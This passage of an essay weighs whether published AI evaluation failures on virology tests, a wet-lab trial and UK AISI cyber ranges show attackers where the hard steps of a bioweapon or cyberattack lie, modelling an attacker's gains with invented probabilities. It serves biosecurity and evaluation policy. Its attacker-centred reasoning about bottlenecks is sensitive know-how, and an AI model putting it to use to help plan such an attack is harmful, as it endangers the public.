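| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | February 2025 | 28% | TakeOverBench |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | TIME |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |

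By the time the test was published, o1 and GPT-4.5 already scored above the virologists' average, so there was no weakness relative to people left to report. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and then the pre-release GPT-5.5 had outscored every expert who took the test.

Models' error rate on the test has fallen slowly. In April 2025, o3 got about 56% of the questions wrong, and a year later GPT-5.5 still got 48% wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did worse than o3, getting 60% wrong.

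An attacker could easily draw the wrong conclusion from these numbers. The average virologist got 78% of the questions wrong, so a model that gets half of them wrong may be a better adviser than he would assume. His conclusion could also soon be out of date. If he had somehow learned GPT-4.5's score when that model was released, he might have decided that AI models were no use for this kind of problem and paid a specialist instead. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released o3, which scored 16 points higher.

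Each score is a single percentage for all 322 questions, so the scores don't identify a hard step either. An attacker could learn far less about the hard steps from the publications about the test than from the trial.

Public accounts of the test also reported the models' success. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who helped write the paper on the test, told TIME that he was a "little nervous" because virtually anyone could now consult a nonjudgmental AI expert in virology. A reader with bad intentions would learn more from that remark than from the news that o3 missed over half the questions. SecureBio also highlighted that frontier models have passed the human experts' baselines when it announced its public dashboard.

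An attacker who acted on the test scores alone would probably be disappointed. In the Cambridge trial, 73 of the 77 beginners who had o3 and Gemini 2.5 did not complete the core sequence. Someone who read about both the test and the trial would learn that a model can answer virologists' questions well and still not get most beginners through the laboratory work. Experts dispute how much of that gap comes from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Whatever the cause, an attacker couldn't tell from the gap alone which task would stop him.

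## Failures reported from cyber tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. The Cambridge trial was slow and expensive because it needed participants, materials and manual skill. A range needs none of these, so AISI can rerun it whenever a new model comes out. AISI published range results several times in 2026, so readers can see how long a published failure stays true.

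### How AISI scores a range

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones that group the steps. A failed run still earns a score for the steps it completed. AISI publishes a chart that shows the average number of steps each model completed, its best and worst runs, and the milestones. Anyone who reads about a failure can therefore see roughly how far the model got.

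AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in ten runs and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten runs.

These averages don't show which steps stopped the models. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven runs averaged about 18. Those seven might all have stopped near step 18, or some might have stopped at step 10 and others at step 25. Similarly, Opus 4.6's average of 16 doesn't mean that step 17 stopped it.

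A test on a range also doesn't show how a model would do on the steps after the one where it gets stuck. In the four-step case, the developer tested each step separately, but on a range, a model that can't get past step two never attempts steps three and four. This happened on Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, which Mythos Preview failed to complete in April. The model got stuck in the part of the range that consisted of ordinary office computing, so AISI cautioned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

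A test can show clearly where a model stopped without showing why. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the scores whether it lacked the skill for the next step or was unable to keep a long plan going. The second explanation is plausible, because Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reports in its benchmark paper *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. If that is why GLM-5.2 stalled, there may be no single hard step to find.

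### How long a failure lasts

The failures on AISI's ranges did not last long. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10 in the earlier result described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By the summer, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones.

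AISI meanwhile built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route for the model to find. AISI spent five months on it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had underestimated what models could do, unlike the experts in the Cambridge biology trial, who had expected too much of them.

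| Range | A model that failed | First model to succeed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6, released February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, announced April 2026 | about two months |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, reported April 2026 | Newer checkpoint of the same model, reported May 2026 | about a month |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, released late June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, released early September 2026 | just over two months |

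There are only three cases, and two of them measure the time between releases rather than between publications. The public had no chance to act on the Zero Energy failure because AISI reported it together with the successes. The table also leaves out failures that have lasted. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Astra solved 39% of the challenges labelled hard but only 30% of those labelled medium, so human labels are an imperfect guide to which challenges are difficult for a model.

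The successes on Zero Energy have limits too, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and no human defenders were watching the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though it gave them no login credentials. AISI plans to correct this in the next version. Meanwhile, AISI no longer has a failure by the newest models to report from its hardest public range.

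Zero Energy may also show where this kind of testing is heading. Without a planted route, a model has no fixed list of steps to get through, so its failure is harder to trace to one step. A more realistic cyber range may reveal less about the hard steps, whereas a more valid biology test may reveal more.

### Doubling times

AISI also estimates how fast models improve on shorter, separate cyber tasks. Like METR, it estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time, but it requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

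A doubling time gives a rough idea of how long a failure will last. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 16 minutes. Suppose the best available model has that figure, and its developer reports that it can't reliably do tasks that take an expert an hour. An hour is nearly two doublings away, so the failure would last about 15 months at eight months per doubling, or about nine months at 4.7 months per doubling.

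Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI's suite has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. When AISI lifted the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time. With only six long tasks, AISI could not say whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

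Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. None of these figures can predict when a model will master a particular step, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. Still, the contrast with biology is large. The best models' error rate on the Virology Capabilities Test fell only a little in a year. At the start of roughly the same period, no model could solve AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, and by the end Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

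A model's failure holds an attacker back for longer if he has to rely on open-weight models. AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. A weakness that disappears from the best models in two months might therefore hold him back for six to nine. That estimate assumes that the gap doesn't widen, and AISI doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to reach the level of the Astra models during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

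### Whether a short life makes a failure harmless

If models fail at a step for only a month or two, an attacker has little time to use that knowledge. If he spends two months finding a specialist for the step, a new model may by then be able to do it for the price of the tokens.

This reassurance is weaker than it appears for cyberattacks, because the attacks can be quick. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete all of The Last Ones. An attacker who already has the other three steps, and knows someone who can do step three this week, can finish long before the failure goes out of date. Work in biology takes much longer, so the same two months would matter more there.

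A reported failure may also become outdated quickly because people can learn from it what to improve. Researchers have diagnosed models' failures on multi-step cyber tasks and then closed much of the gap by adding tooling. An attacker with the right skills could presumably work on a reported weakness too. On this view, the speed at which failures become outdated is part of the hazard, because each report helps people get models to succeed where they had failed.

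But there is little sign that publication caused the improvements in AISI's series. The checkpoint that completed Cooling Tower appeared about a month after AISI reported the failure, and Anthropic was presumably already working on it. A developer can also run its own tests without waiting for a public report. Withholding the failure would mainly have kept it from outsiders, including anyone building tools for attackers. From the report, they would have learned only that Mythos Preview got stuck somewhere in the office-computing part of the range. To fix the weakness, they would need to know its cause, and they couldn't learn that from a score for steps completed.

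### Trying again is cheap

Anyone with access to a model can try it on a software task and see whether it fails. AISI estimates that one run on a range with 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. Ten runs with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850, a tiny fraction of the cost of the Cambridge trial. Runs on Zero Energy cost somewhat more. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security.

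According to CSIS, the two fields differ because cyber operations take place entirely online, where a model can work directly with code and networks, whereas in biology someone with good advice still needs materials and a laboratory. An attacker could often learn the result of a failed cyber test for himself in a day, unlike the result of the Cambridge trial. Premise 2 may be true when the report comes out, because he didn't yet know the result, but the report saves him only a little money and time.

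AISI's runs are cheap because the range already exists. An attacker doesn't have Zero Energy or five months to build something like it, but he doesn't need it because he cares about his own plan rather than a fair comparison between models.

AISI often tests closed models with their safeguards off. Ordinary users can't turn the safeguards off, and a developer may detect and ban someone who keeps trying. A user can therefore learn from AISI's report about a failure he couldn't have discovered himself, but only in a version of the model he can't use. If he finds a way to use that version, he can test it himself, so the published failure adds little in either case. The situation is simpler for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and run tests that no developer can monitor.

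A live, defended network is risky for an attacker to test on, because a failed attempt might give him away. A published failure on that kind of target could spare him the risk, but AISI's ranges don't include one. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated protection, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. AISI has said it wants to add active monitoring and real-time response to future ranges, and failures there would be more useful to an attacker than those it has published so far.

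### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind analysis, set out to find the hard steps in an attack. It argues that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. Ordinary test scores don't help defenders much with this, because a company can't tell from a model's good score on one type of hacking puzzle which of its defences to strengthen. The framework is meant to link test results to those decisions.

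The method has four stages. The researchers first studied over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and chose seven common types of attack. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each type. Next, they selected tests of whether a model could make those bottlenecks cheaper to get through. Finally, they ran the tests, aiming to produce a score for how much a model could change an attacker's costs.

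To check the bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major past attacks. Each expert studied two attacks and estimated the working days and expenses for every phase, assuming an average Google security expert did the work without AI. A second expert then reviewed or compared the estimates. Rodriguez and colleagues call a phase a bottleneck if it needs at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

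That definition is broad. The paper divides an attack into seven phases, so if they all cost the same, each would account for about 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. An expensive phase also may not be the one most likely to stop an attacker, who may have plenty of money but lack a particular skill. The averages are sensitive to outliers, and a single attack raised the average cost of one phase from $16,500 to $525,000. The paper does show that costs were spread more evenly in major data breaches than in other kinds of attack, so the bottleneck depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

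The researchers then gave an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 private challenges, with a limit of 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It often made small errors in long sequences of commands and fell back on generic plans. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers a breakthrough, and that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. They also found that existing evaluations neglected some phases of an attack where models showed promise.

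An attacker who read this paper would find the average cost of each phase and the model's success rate for each group of skills. These figures come much closer to showing where the hard steps remain than any score from a cyber range. The paper doesn't discuss whether attackers might use it. It explains that the challenges were private to keep them out of models' training data, and gives no security reason. Google's decision to publish shows that it expected defenders to benefit, but the paper has no evidence of how either side has used the analysis.

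The paper's reports of model failures also go out of date faster than its cost estimates. Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures from early 2025 are of little use to someone choosing a model at the end of 2026, but a new model doesn't change the estimates of what each phase costs skilled people working without AI. A rule that restricted only reports of model failures would still have allowed publication of those estimates and the Cambridge trial's figures for beginners without models. Google's estimates also describe attacks that criminals and governments had already carried out, so at least some attackers knew from experience which parts were hard.

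## Whether the hard steps are already known

Few people know from experience what is hard about making a biological weapon. But historians have interviewed some of them, and researchers described the main barriers long before anyone tested a language model on them. If an attacker can find the hard steps in existing publications, premise 2 is false, and he learns nothing new from a report of what a model failed at.

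### Barriers in past weapons programmes

The best-known account, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It compares five bioweapons programmes: the large American and Soviet programmes, smaller ones in Iraq and South Africa, and one run by Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Such programmes rarely produced the expected results, regardless of spending. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the greatest barrier was specialised knowledge, much of it tacit.

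She divides tacit knowledge into two kinds. People could put the first kind into words, but they usually notice it and pass it on only when they work side by side. The second kind is unconscious or too complicated to explain, and a newcomer picks it up only through long collaboration. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book with its author's reply, gives some examples. One influenza experiment that alarmed governments took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and the published article was eight pages long. In the early 2000s the US government struggled to reproduce a material for its own nuclear missiles, partly because specialists had retired.

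The book's other theme is organisation. A large project needs people with different skills who trust one another and share what they learn, and weapons programmes were often bad at this. Fear and political interference led some Soviet scientists to fake results. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one by the 1960s, despite starting 20 years earlier. The American programme also suffered from poor coordination and repeated reorganisations. Aum Shinrikyo lost practical know-how when it moved its work to a new site. In an earlier article with the same title, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) adds that secrecy makes these problems worse, because people in a covert programme can't freely share what they know.

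None of this is hidden. At a 2015 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, the US delegation submitted a paper on tacit knowledge that cited her work. She wants officials to talk more about the barriers, hoping to deter people from trying to build such weapons. Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers, wonders whether it would be better to let them waste their time trying. She answers that a project that is impossible in one setting may be possible in another, and that American intelligence has a poor record of telling the difference.

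So the reply to premise 2 has considerable support. Still, most of the barriers in the book aren't specific steps, since bad management and missing teamwork slow down every part of a project. In the four-step case, an attacker who read the whole book would learn that he needs experienced colleagues and time, which is useful, but not that step three is his bottleneck.

An attacker might also have a different goal from the state programmes in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. Another reviewer, Jacques Hymans, complains that the book never clearly defines success, so readers can't tell how much harm the barriers would prevent. He points to an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 that could have killed tens of thousands of people, at a time when the book treats the weapon as unfinished. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a footnote defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties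 when delivered, and that an agent alone doesn't qualify. Her definition is reasonable for a history of state programmes, but someone with a cruder aim may not face all the obstacles those programmes did.

### The same barriers in research on AI

Researchers who study AI and biology have mostly repeated this older literature. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, reviews the early studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. The two largest, one of them OpenAI's, found no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. Peppin and colleagues argue that even a clear advantage would not have helped with most of the steps in an attack, since getting information is usually an early one. An attacker would still need specialist training, equipment, materials and a good understanding of laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues mention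 estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

The preprint of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cites publications on these barriers from 2013 and 2014, years before chatbots could discuss laboratory work. This is about the most direct evidence that the hard steps were already known. In 2024, a model's failure to help someone complete the practical stages would not have surprised anyone who knew the field.

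In 2025 Epoch AI examined whether the biology tests of eight AI companies addressed the objections of the most sceptical critics. It found that the tests largely left out two physical bottlenecks: the tacit knowledge that people learn with their hands, and access to a working laboratory. The Cambridge trial later measured the hands-on knowledge, but it supplied the laboratory and so left out most of the problem of access.

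Epoch AI isn't sure how much manual skill and laboratory access matter as bottlenecks. Virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. Anyone reading about the subject will still meet these two barriers first, but a question-and-answer test can't measure them. When a model fails such a test, it fails at something narrower, so an attacker can't look it up in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley or Peppin, though it may also be too minor to matter.

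In cybersecurity, defenders already publish the steps of an attack. Researchers at Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, released a model in 2011 that divides an intrusion into seven stages. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a free catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. Nobody needs an evaluation report to learn the stages, but these lists don't show which stages are hard. That is partly why Google DeepMind asked its experts to estimate costs.

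Cyberattackers also have much more experience to learn from than biological attackers do. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Georgetown University researcher Steph Batalis notes that there have been a huge number of cyberattacks, both successful and failed, but fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. She concludes that it is hard to say whether lack of knowledge or something else stops people from using biological weapons. If a specialist can't tell, attackers' existing knowledge is less complete than the reply assumes.

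### What specialists know and beginners don't

Beginners may not know about a barrier that specialists have discussed for years. Lewis and colleagues account for this in their advice on what to publish. They argue that people can share easily discovered facts widely if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, who already know these facts or will soon work them out. Publicising even these facts can be risky if there are many unsophisticated attackers, many of whom would never have worked them out.

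The number of potential attackers who learn the hard step from publication could vary widely. If 1,000 people want to cause some harm and one in ten would have identified the hard step without help, publication could inform up to 900 more. If the only people who want to cause the harm are three professional teams that already know the hard step, publication would inform none of them.

Some evidence suggests that attackers have not known what the barriers were. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly calling them simple to make. Aum Shinrikyo's leader speculated that Americans called such weapons easy to make in order to trick terrorists into wasting their efforts. Neither man seems to have started with a good idea of what would be hard. But both made these remarks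 well before Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, so they show only what attackers knew when the public message was that the work was easy.

Specialists weren't much better informed. Montgomery wrote in 2016 that most academics and policymakers in the field saw materials and equipment as the only important obstacles. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), a review of the same book, Adalja admits that he had given lectures "countless times" repeating the standard story that bioweapons were getting easier to make, although he used to add that the work took a lot of tacit knowledge. A fact can be in print for years without much changing what people in the field believe, let alone people outside it.

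That gap has probably narrowed. A beginner in 2026 doesn't have to find the right book, because he can ask a chatbot what the literature says. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that typing a question and getting a synthesised answer is starkly different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". He was warning about what models can do for attackers, but his point also implies that general facts about the barriers are now easy for almost anyone to get, so a report that repeats them adds less.

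Beginners also vary in what they could do with this information. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same biological information can be dangerous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a would-be terrorist lacks the money, equipment or skill to use it, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. Their argument about large numbers of unsophisticated attackers therefore applies more strongly to cyberattacks than to biology. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices, and a trained virologist already knows, without an evaluation report, that laboratory work is difficult.

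### The dispute over tacit knowledge

An attacker can't simply look up the answer if experts disagree about a barrier, as they do about tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the think tank RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give people a false sense of security by relying on this barrier. In an earlier version, they call it a mistake to assume that developing a biological weapon requires such skills. They identify what they call the elements of success in technical projects and argue that language models can describe these in words. After long conversations with three models from 2024, they concluded that models could already guide a motivated user.

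Brent and McKelvey cite the case of a Norwegian extremist who managed some complex chemistry in order to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can succeed at difficult technical work. But it is weak evidence against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose argument rests on the special difficulty of working with living organisms, which change and react unpredictably to handling. In the conversations, the models gave instructions that Brent and McKelvey judged accurate, but she expects accurate instructions to be insufficient. Very few of the beginners in Cambridge finished the core tasks, even though they had newer models.

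The trial doesn't refute Brent and McKelvey either. They wrote about motivated users, who might persist for far longer than the trial lasted.

Others also think models are lowering this barrier. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, one way language models can help inexperienced people is by substituting for tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire. o3's score on SecureBio's virology test shocked Götting and his colleagues, who had designed the test to probe hands-on knowledge. He suggests that people may call such knowledge tacit because they can't keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can.

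Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's two kinds of tacit knowledge help explain the two sides' disagreement. If laboratory newcomers mostly lack the first kind, which people could put into words but rarely do, a model trained on enough text may have absorbed a lot of it. If they mostly lack the second kind, better answers from a model won't help much. Nobody has measured how much of each kind they lack. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction, and thinks high scores on written tests should sway people who see tacit knowledge in general as the obstacle, but not those who mean manual skill in particular. Participants at a January 2026 meeting of experts named tacit knowledge among the things that make rigorous evaluation difficult in biology (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

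So the importance of the barrier is unsettled, and everyone, including attackers, can learn something from a good trial. The forecasters' mistakes about the Cambridge trial also support this conclusion.

However, an attacker who reads both sides of this dispute will learn that the hard steps are the ones that require hands-on skill. Brent and McKelvey disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about how high that barrier is, but both sides name it. The forecasters misjudged how often beginners fail, which doesn't mean they overlooked a hard step.

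The trial's completion rates for individual tasks are better evidence for premise 2, because they surprised even the researchers and an attacker could not have found them in the older literature.

### What is new about a particular model

The histories can't cover what a given model can do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explained in 2014 why practical skill mattered, but she couldn't know which steps GPT-5.5 would make easier. A report that model M fails at step three provides new information, even if everyone has known for decades that step three is difficult without a model.

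Some evaluators have treated this pairing of a model with its results as the sensitive part. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) published a model's results by broad category but withheld its name, which left readers not knowing which model to use. The model refused so few requests that they thought publicising its performance could be an information hazard. Their worry was about a model that answered too readily, and they don't claim that naming a model that fails would be equally risky.

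This objection is correct but incomplete, and it is the hardest of the four to answer. The cyber tests showed, however, that facts about what models fail at soon go out of date and are often easy to discover. Facts about failures that persist across several generations of models stay accurate for longer, but by then those failures are usually common knowledge.

If evaluators take the sceptics' advice, they will produce more new facts. Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study how models interact with every stage of the pathway, including skills and facilities, and Epoch AI thinks that only laboratory trials can answer some of the objections. Both recommendations are sensible, but following them would produce much more detailed findings about the practical stages than the histories contain. The claim that attackers already know the hard steps would then be less true of each new report.

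### A test for a single report

Premise 2 is therefore true of only some reports. An editor or developer can ask whether a given report repeats a known category of difficulty or identifies a specific obstacle that isn't in the public literature. Lewis and colleagues suggest a related standard, that information is highly risky only if it adds significantly to what people can already do with widely available sources.

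The four-step case shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the attacker has read that practical work is usually the obstacle, and that steps two and three are the practical ones. He gives those two steps a 45% chance each of being his bottleneck, and steps one and four 5% each. These figures and those that follow are invented.

| What he reads next | His estimate that step three is the bottleneck |
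|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| A report that practical work was the obstacle, from a source that is right 80% of the time | 49% |
| A report that step three was the obstacle, from a source that is right 80% of the time | 91% |
| A report that step three was the obstacle, from a source that is right 40% of the time | 62% |

The calculation assumes that a source naming a single step, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the other three. The first report barely changes his mind, because he already believed it. The second leaves him nearly certain. The last row is an undiagnosed failure, which might be due to a refusal or a broken grader, and it changes his beliefs much less than the diagnosed one.

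By this test, the main finding of the Cambridge trial repeats a known category of difficulty, essentially that beginners find laboratory work hard with or without a model. The trial's completion rates for separate tasks give more detail than the literature did. Google DeepMind's remark about "key bottleneck stages" doesn't identify even a category, and AISI's report on Cooling Tower identifies only a broad area.

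An editor has to compare the report with everything already public, including other evaluations. If one developer reports that its model's users struggled with the practical steps, and another reports that its users had no trouble with step two, a reader can infer that step three is the hard one, even though neither report names it.

The comparison also requires someone who knows the literature, and AI developers may not employ such a person or may not know enough about attackers to judge. Anthropic has acknowledged, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that restricted access to information limits its understanding of who the attackers are and what they need. An editor can still apply the test without seeing classified research, because most attackers can't read it either. Classified research may matter more when deciding whether an obstacle that looks new is important enough to leave out.

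Developers could publish much of what they now omit without showing attackers where the hard steps remain. For example, Epoch AI found model reports that didn't give the range of possible scores on a test or say who had done the red-teaming.

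## What knowing the hard step is worth to an attacker

Suppose a report correctly identifies step three as the bottleneck, and the attacker did not know this. Premises 1 and 2 are then true, but the report helps him only if he redirects his effort (premise 3) and can get other help with step three (premise 4). A small calculation shows how much each condition matters.

### A model of the four steps

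In an invented example, an attacker has a 90% chance of completing step one, 80% for step two, 10% for step three and 70% for step four. If the steps are independent, his chance of completing the pathway is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.05. He can get outside help with one step, which would raise his chance at that step to 0.9.

| Step he gets help with | His chance of completing the pathway |
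|---|---|
| None | 0.050 |
| Step one | 0.050 |
| Step two | 0.057 |
| Step three | 0.454 |
| Step four | 0.065 |

An attacker who chose a step at random would have an average chance of success of about 0.16. One who had read the report would choose step three and have a chance of about 0.45. The report therefore raises his chance by about 0.30, six times the chance he started with. All of that gain comes from showing him where to use help he could already get.

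If he would have chosen step three anyway, perhaps because he was already stuck there, the report is worth nothing to him. Many attackers would be somewhere in between. Someone who has read that practical work is usually the obstacle might suspect steps two and three equally and pick one at random. His average without the report would be about 0.26, so the report would add about 0.20. He has already gained a third of what the report would otherwise have been worth from the older literature.

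The report may also be wrong about step three, for instance because the model refused the task. Suppose such reports name the right step 40% of the time and otherwise name one of the other three at random. An attacker who followed such a report would average about 0.22, only 0.06 better than guessing. Whenever the report was wrong, he would do much worse than by guessing.

Premise 4 matters just as much. If the best available help could raise his chance of completing step three to only 0.15, getting help with that step would give him an overall chance of about 0.08, compared with 0.06 if he chose a step at random, and the report would be worth about 0.01. If help could raise his chance at step three to only 0.12, he would do better to ignore the report and get help with step four.

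An attacker gains the most from help with the step where it most increases his overall chance of success, which may not be the hardest step. Raising his chance at one step from 0.1 to 0.9 makes his overall chance nine times as high, while raising it to 0.15 makes his overall chance only one and a half times as high. He can learn from a failure report that his chance at that step is low, but not how far help could raise it.

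### What the model leaves out

In the model, the attacker gets help with only one step. If he could pay for help with two, knowing that step three was hard would add about 0.23. With three it would add about 0.13, and with all four it would add nothing, because he would have help with step three anyway. So a well-funded group gains less from the report than a group that has to choose which steps to get help with.

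A very weak attacker gains little too. If his chance of success at each step were 0.1, help with any one step would still leave him with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing them all. The report is most useful to someone who is good at every step but one and doesn't know which one, and such people are probably rare.

Success at one step is unlikely to be independent of success at the others. If half of all attackers can do step two and half can do step three, then under the model 25% can do both, but the share could be 50% if the same people are good at both. A skilled collaborator recruited for step three may also improve the attacker's chances at steps two and four, in which case picking exactly the right step matters less.

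In the model, the attacker also has to choose before he starts. In reality he can begin, fail at step three and then look for help. In that case the report saves him the time and money of a failed attempt, which may be worth much less than a 0.30 gain in his chance of success. The full gain is realistic only if he gets one attempt, or if a failed attempt would use up his money or give him away.

Finally, the model treats the list of steps as fixed, although an attacker might find a route with fewer. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a more general version of this model in *Who Should We Fear More* to ask whether many poorly resourced actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. In their model, the steps are independent and more powerful actors have a better chance at each one. As a result, a powerful actor is the more likely source of any attack that happens, even though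 weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

Suppose one strong actor has a 0.9 chance of completing each step of an attack, and 1,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance. If the attack has four steps, the expected number of successes is about 0.66 for the strong actor and 0.1 for all the weak actors together. If it has three, the figures rise to 0.73 and 1.0. A way around a step could therefore be more dangerous than help with it, and a report that a model failed at step three does not give attackers a way around that step.

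Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do, which supports giving it special attention. An attacker may still gain little from learning which step is hardest, because the gain depends on the help he can get.

### Where other help could come from

Other help comes broadly from people, services, specialised software and later AI models. A skilled person might provide the hands-on ability that some people in the dispute over tacit knowledge think no model can provide. But the attacker has to find someone willing, and anyone he approaches may report him. Specialised software often requires expertise, which may be what he lacks.

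Companies that sell technical services can check their customers and refuse suspicious orders. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) calls tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA vital to keeping the building blocks of dangerous biology in the right hands. An attacker who goes to such a company for help has to get past a check he would have avoided by working alone.

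Waiting for a later model exposes an attacker much less, and in cyber tests some failures disappeared within a couple of months. But an attacker who plans to wait has little use for the report, because he can try his whole plan again with each new model and see how far he gets.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, gives some idea of how large the risk of exposure might be. It estimates the risk that a lone attacker or a very small group causes an epidemic. Righetti assumes that between a third and two-thirds of people with the technical ability would still be caught or stopped, depending on their training. This assumption rests heavily on judgement and covers every way an attack might be stopped, not just exposure through seeking help.

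If seeking help carried a one-in-three chance that someone would stop the attacker, his chance of success with help at step three would fall from 0.45 to 0.30, and the value of the report would fall from 0.30 to 0.20. He would still have a much better chance than by working alone, so the risk of exposure doesn't refute premise 4. But it does give him a reason to hesitate, especially if he fears prison.

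### Supplying the missing piece and pointing at it

Lewis and colleagues justify their warning about hard-to-discover information by comparing a dangerous project to a puzzle. The project requires several pieces of information, and the piece that is hardest to discover helps a bad actor most. Each piece is less hazardous while many others remain unknown.

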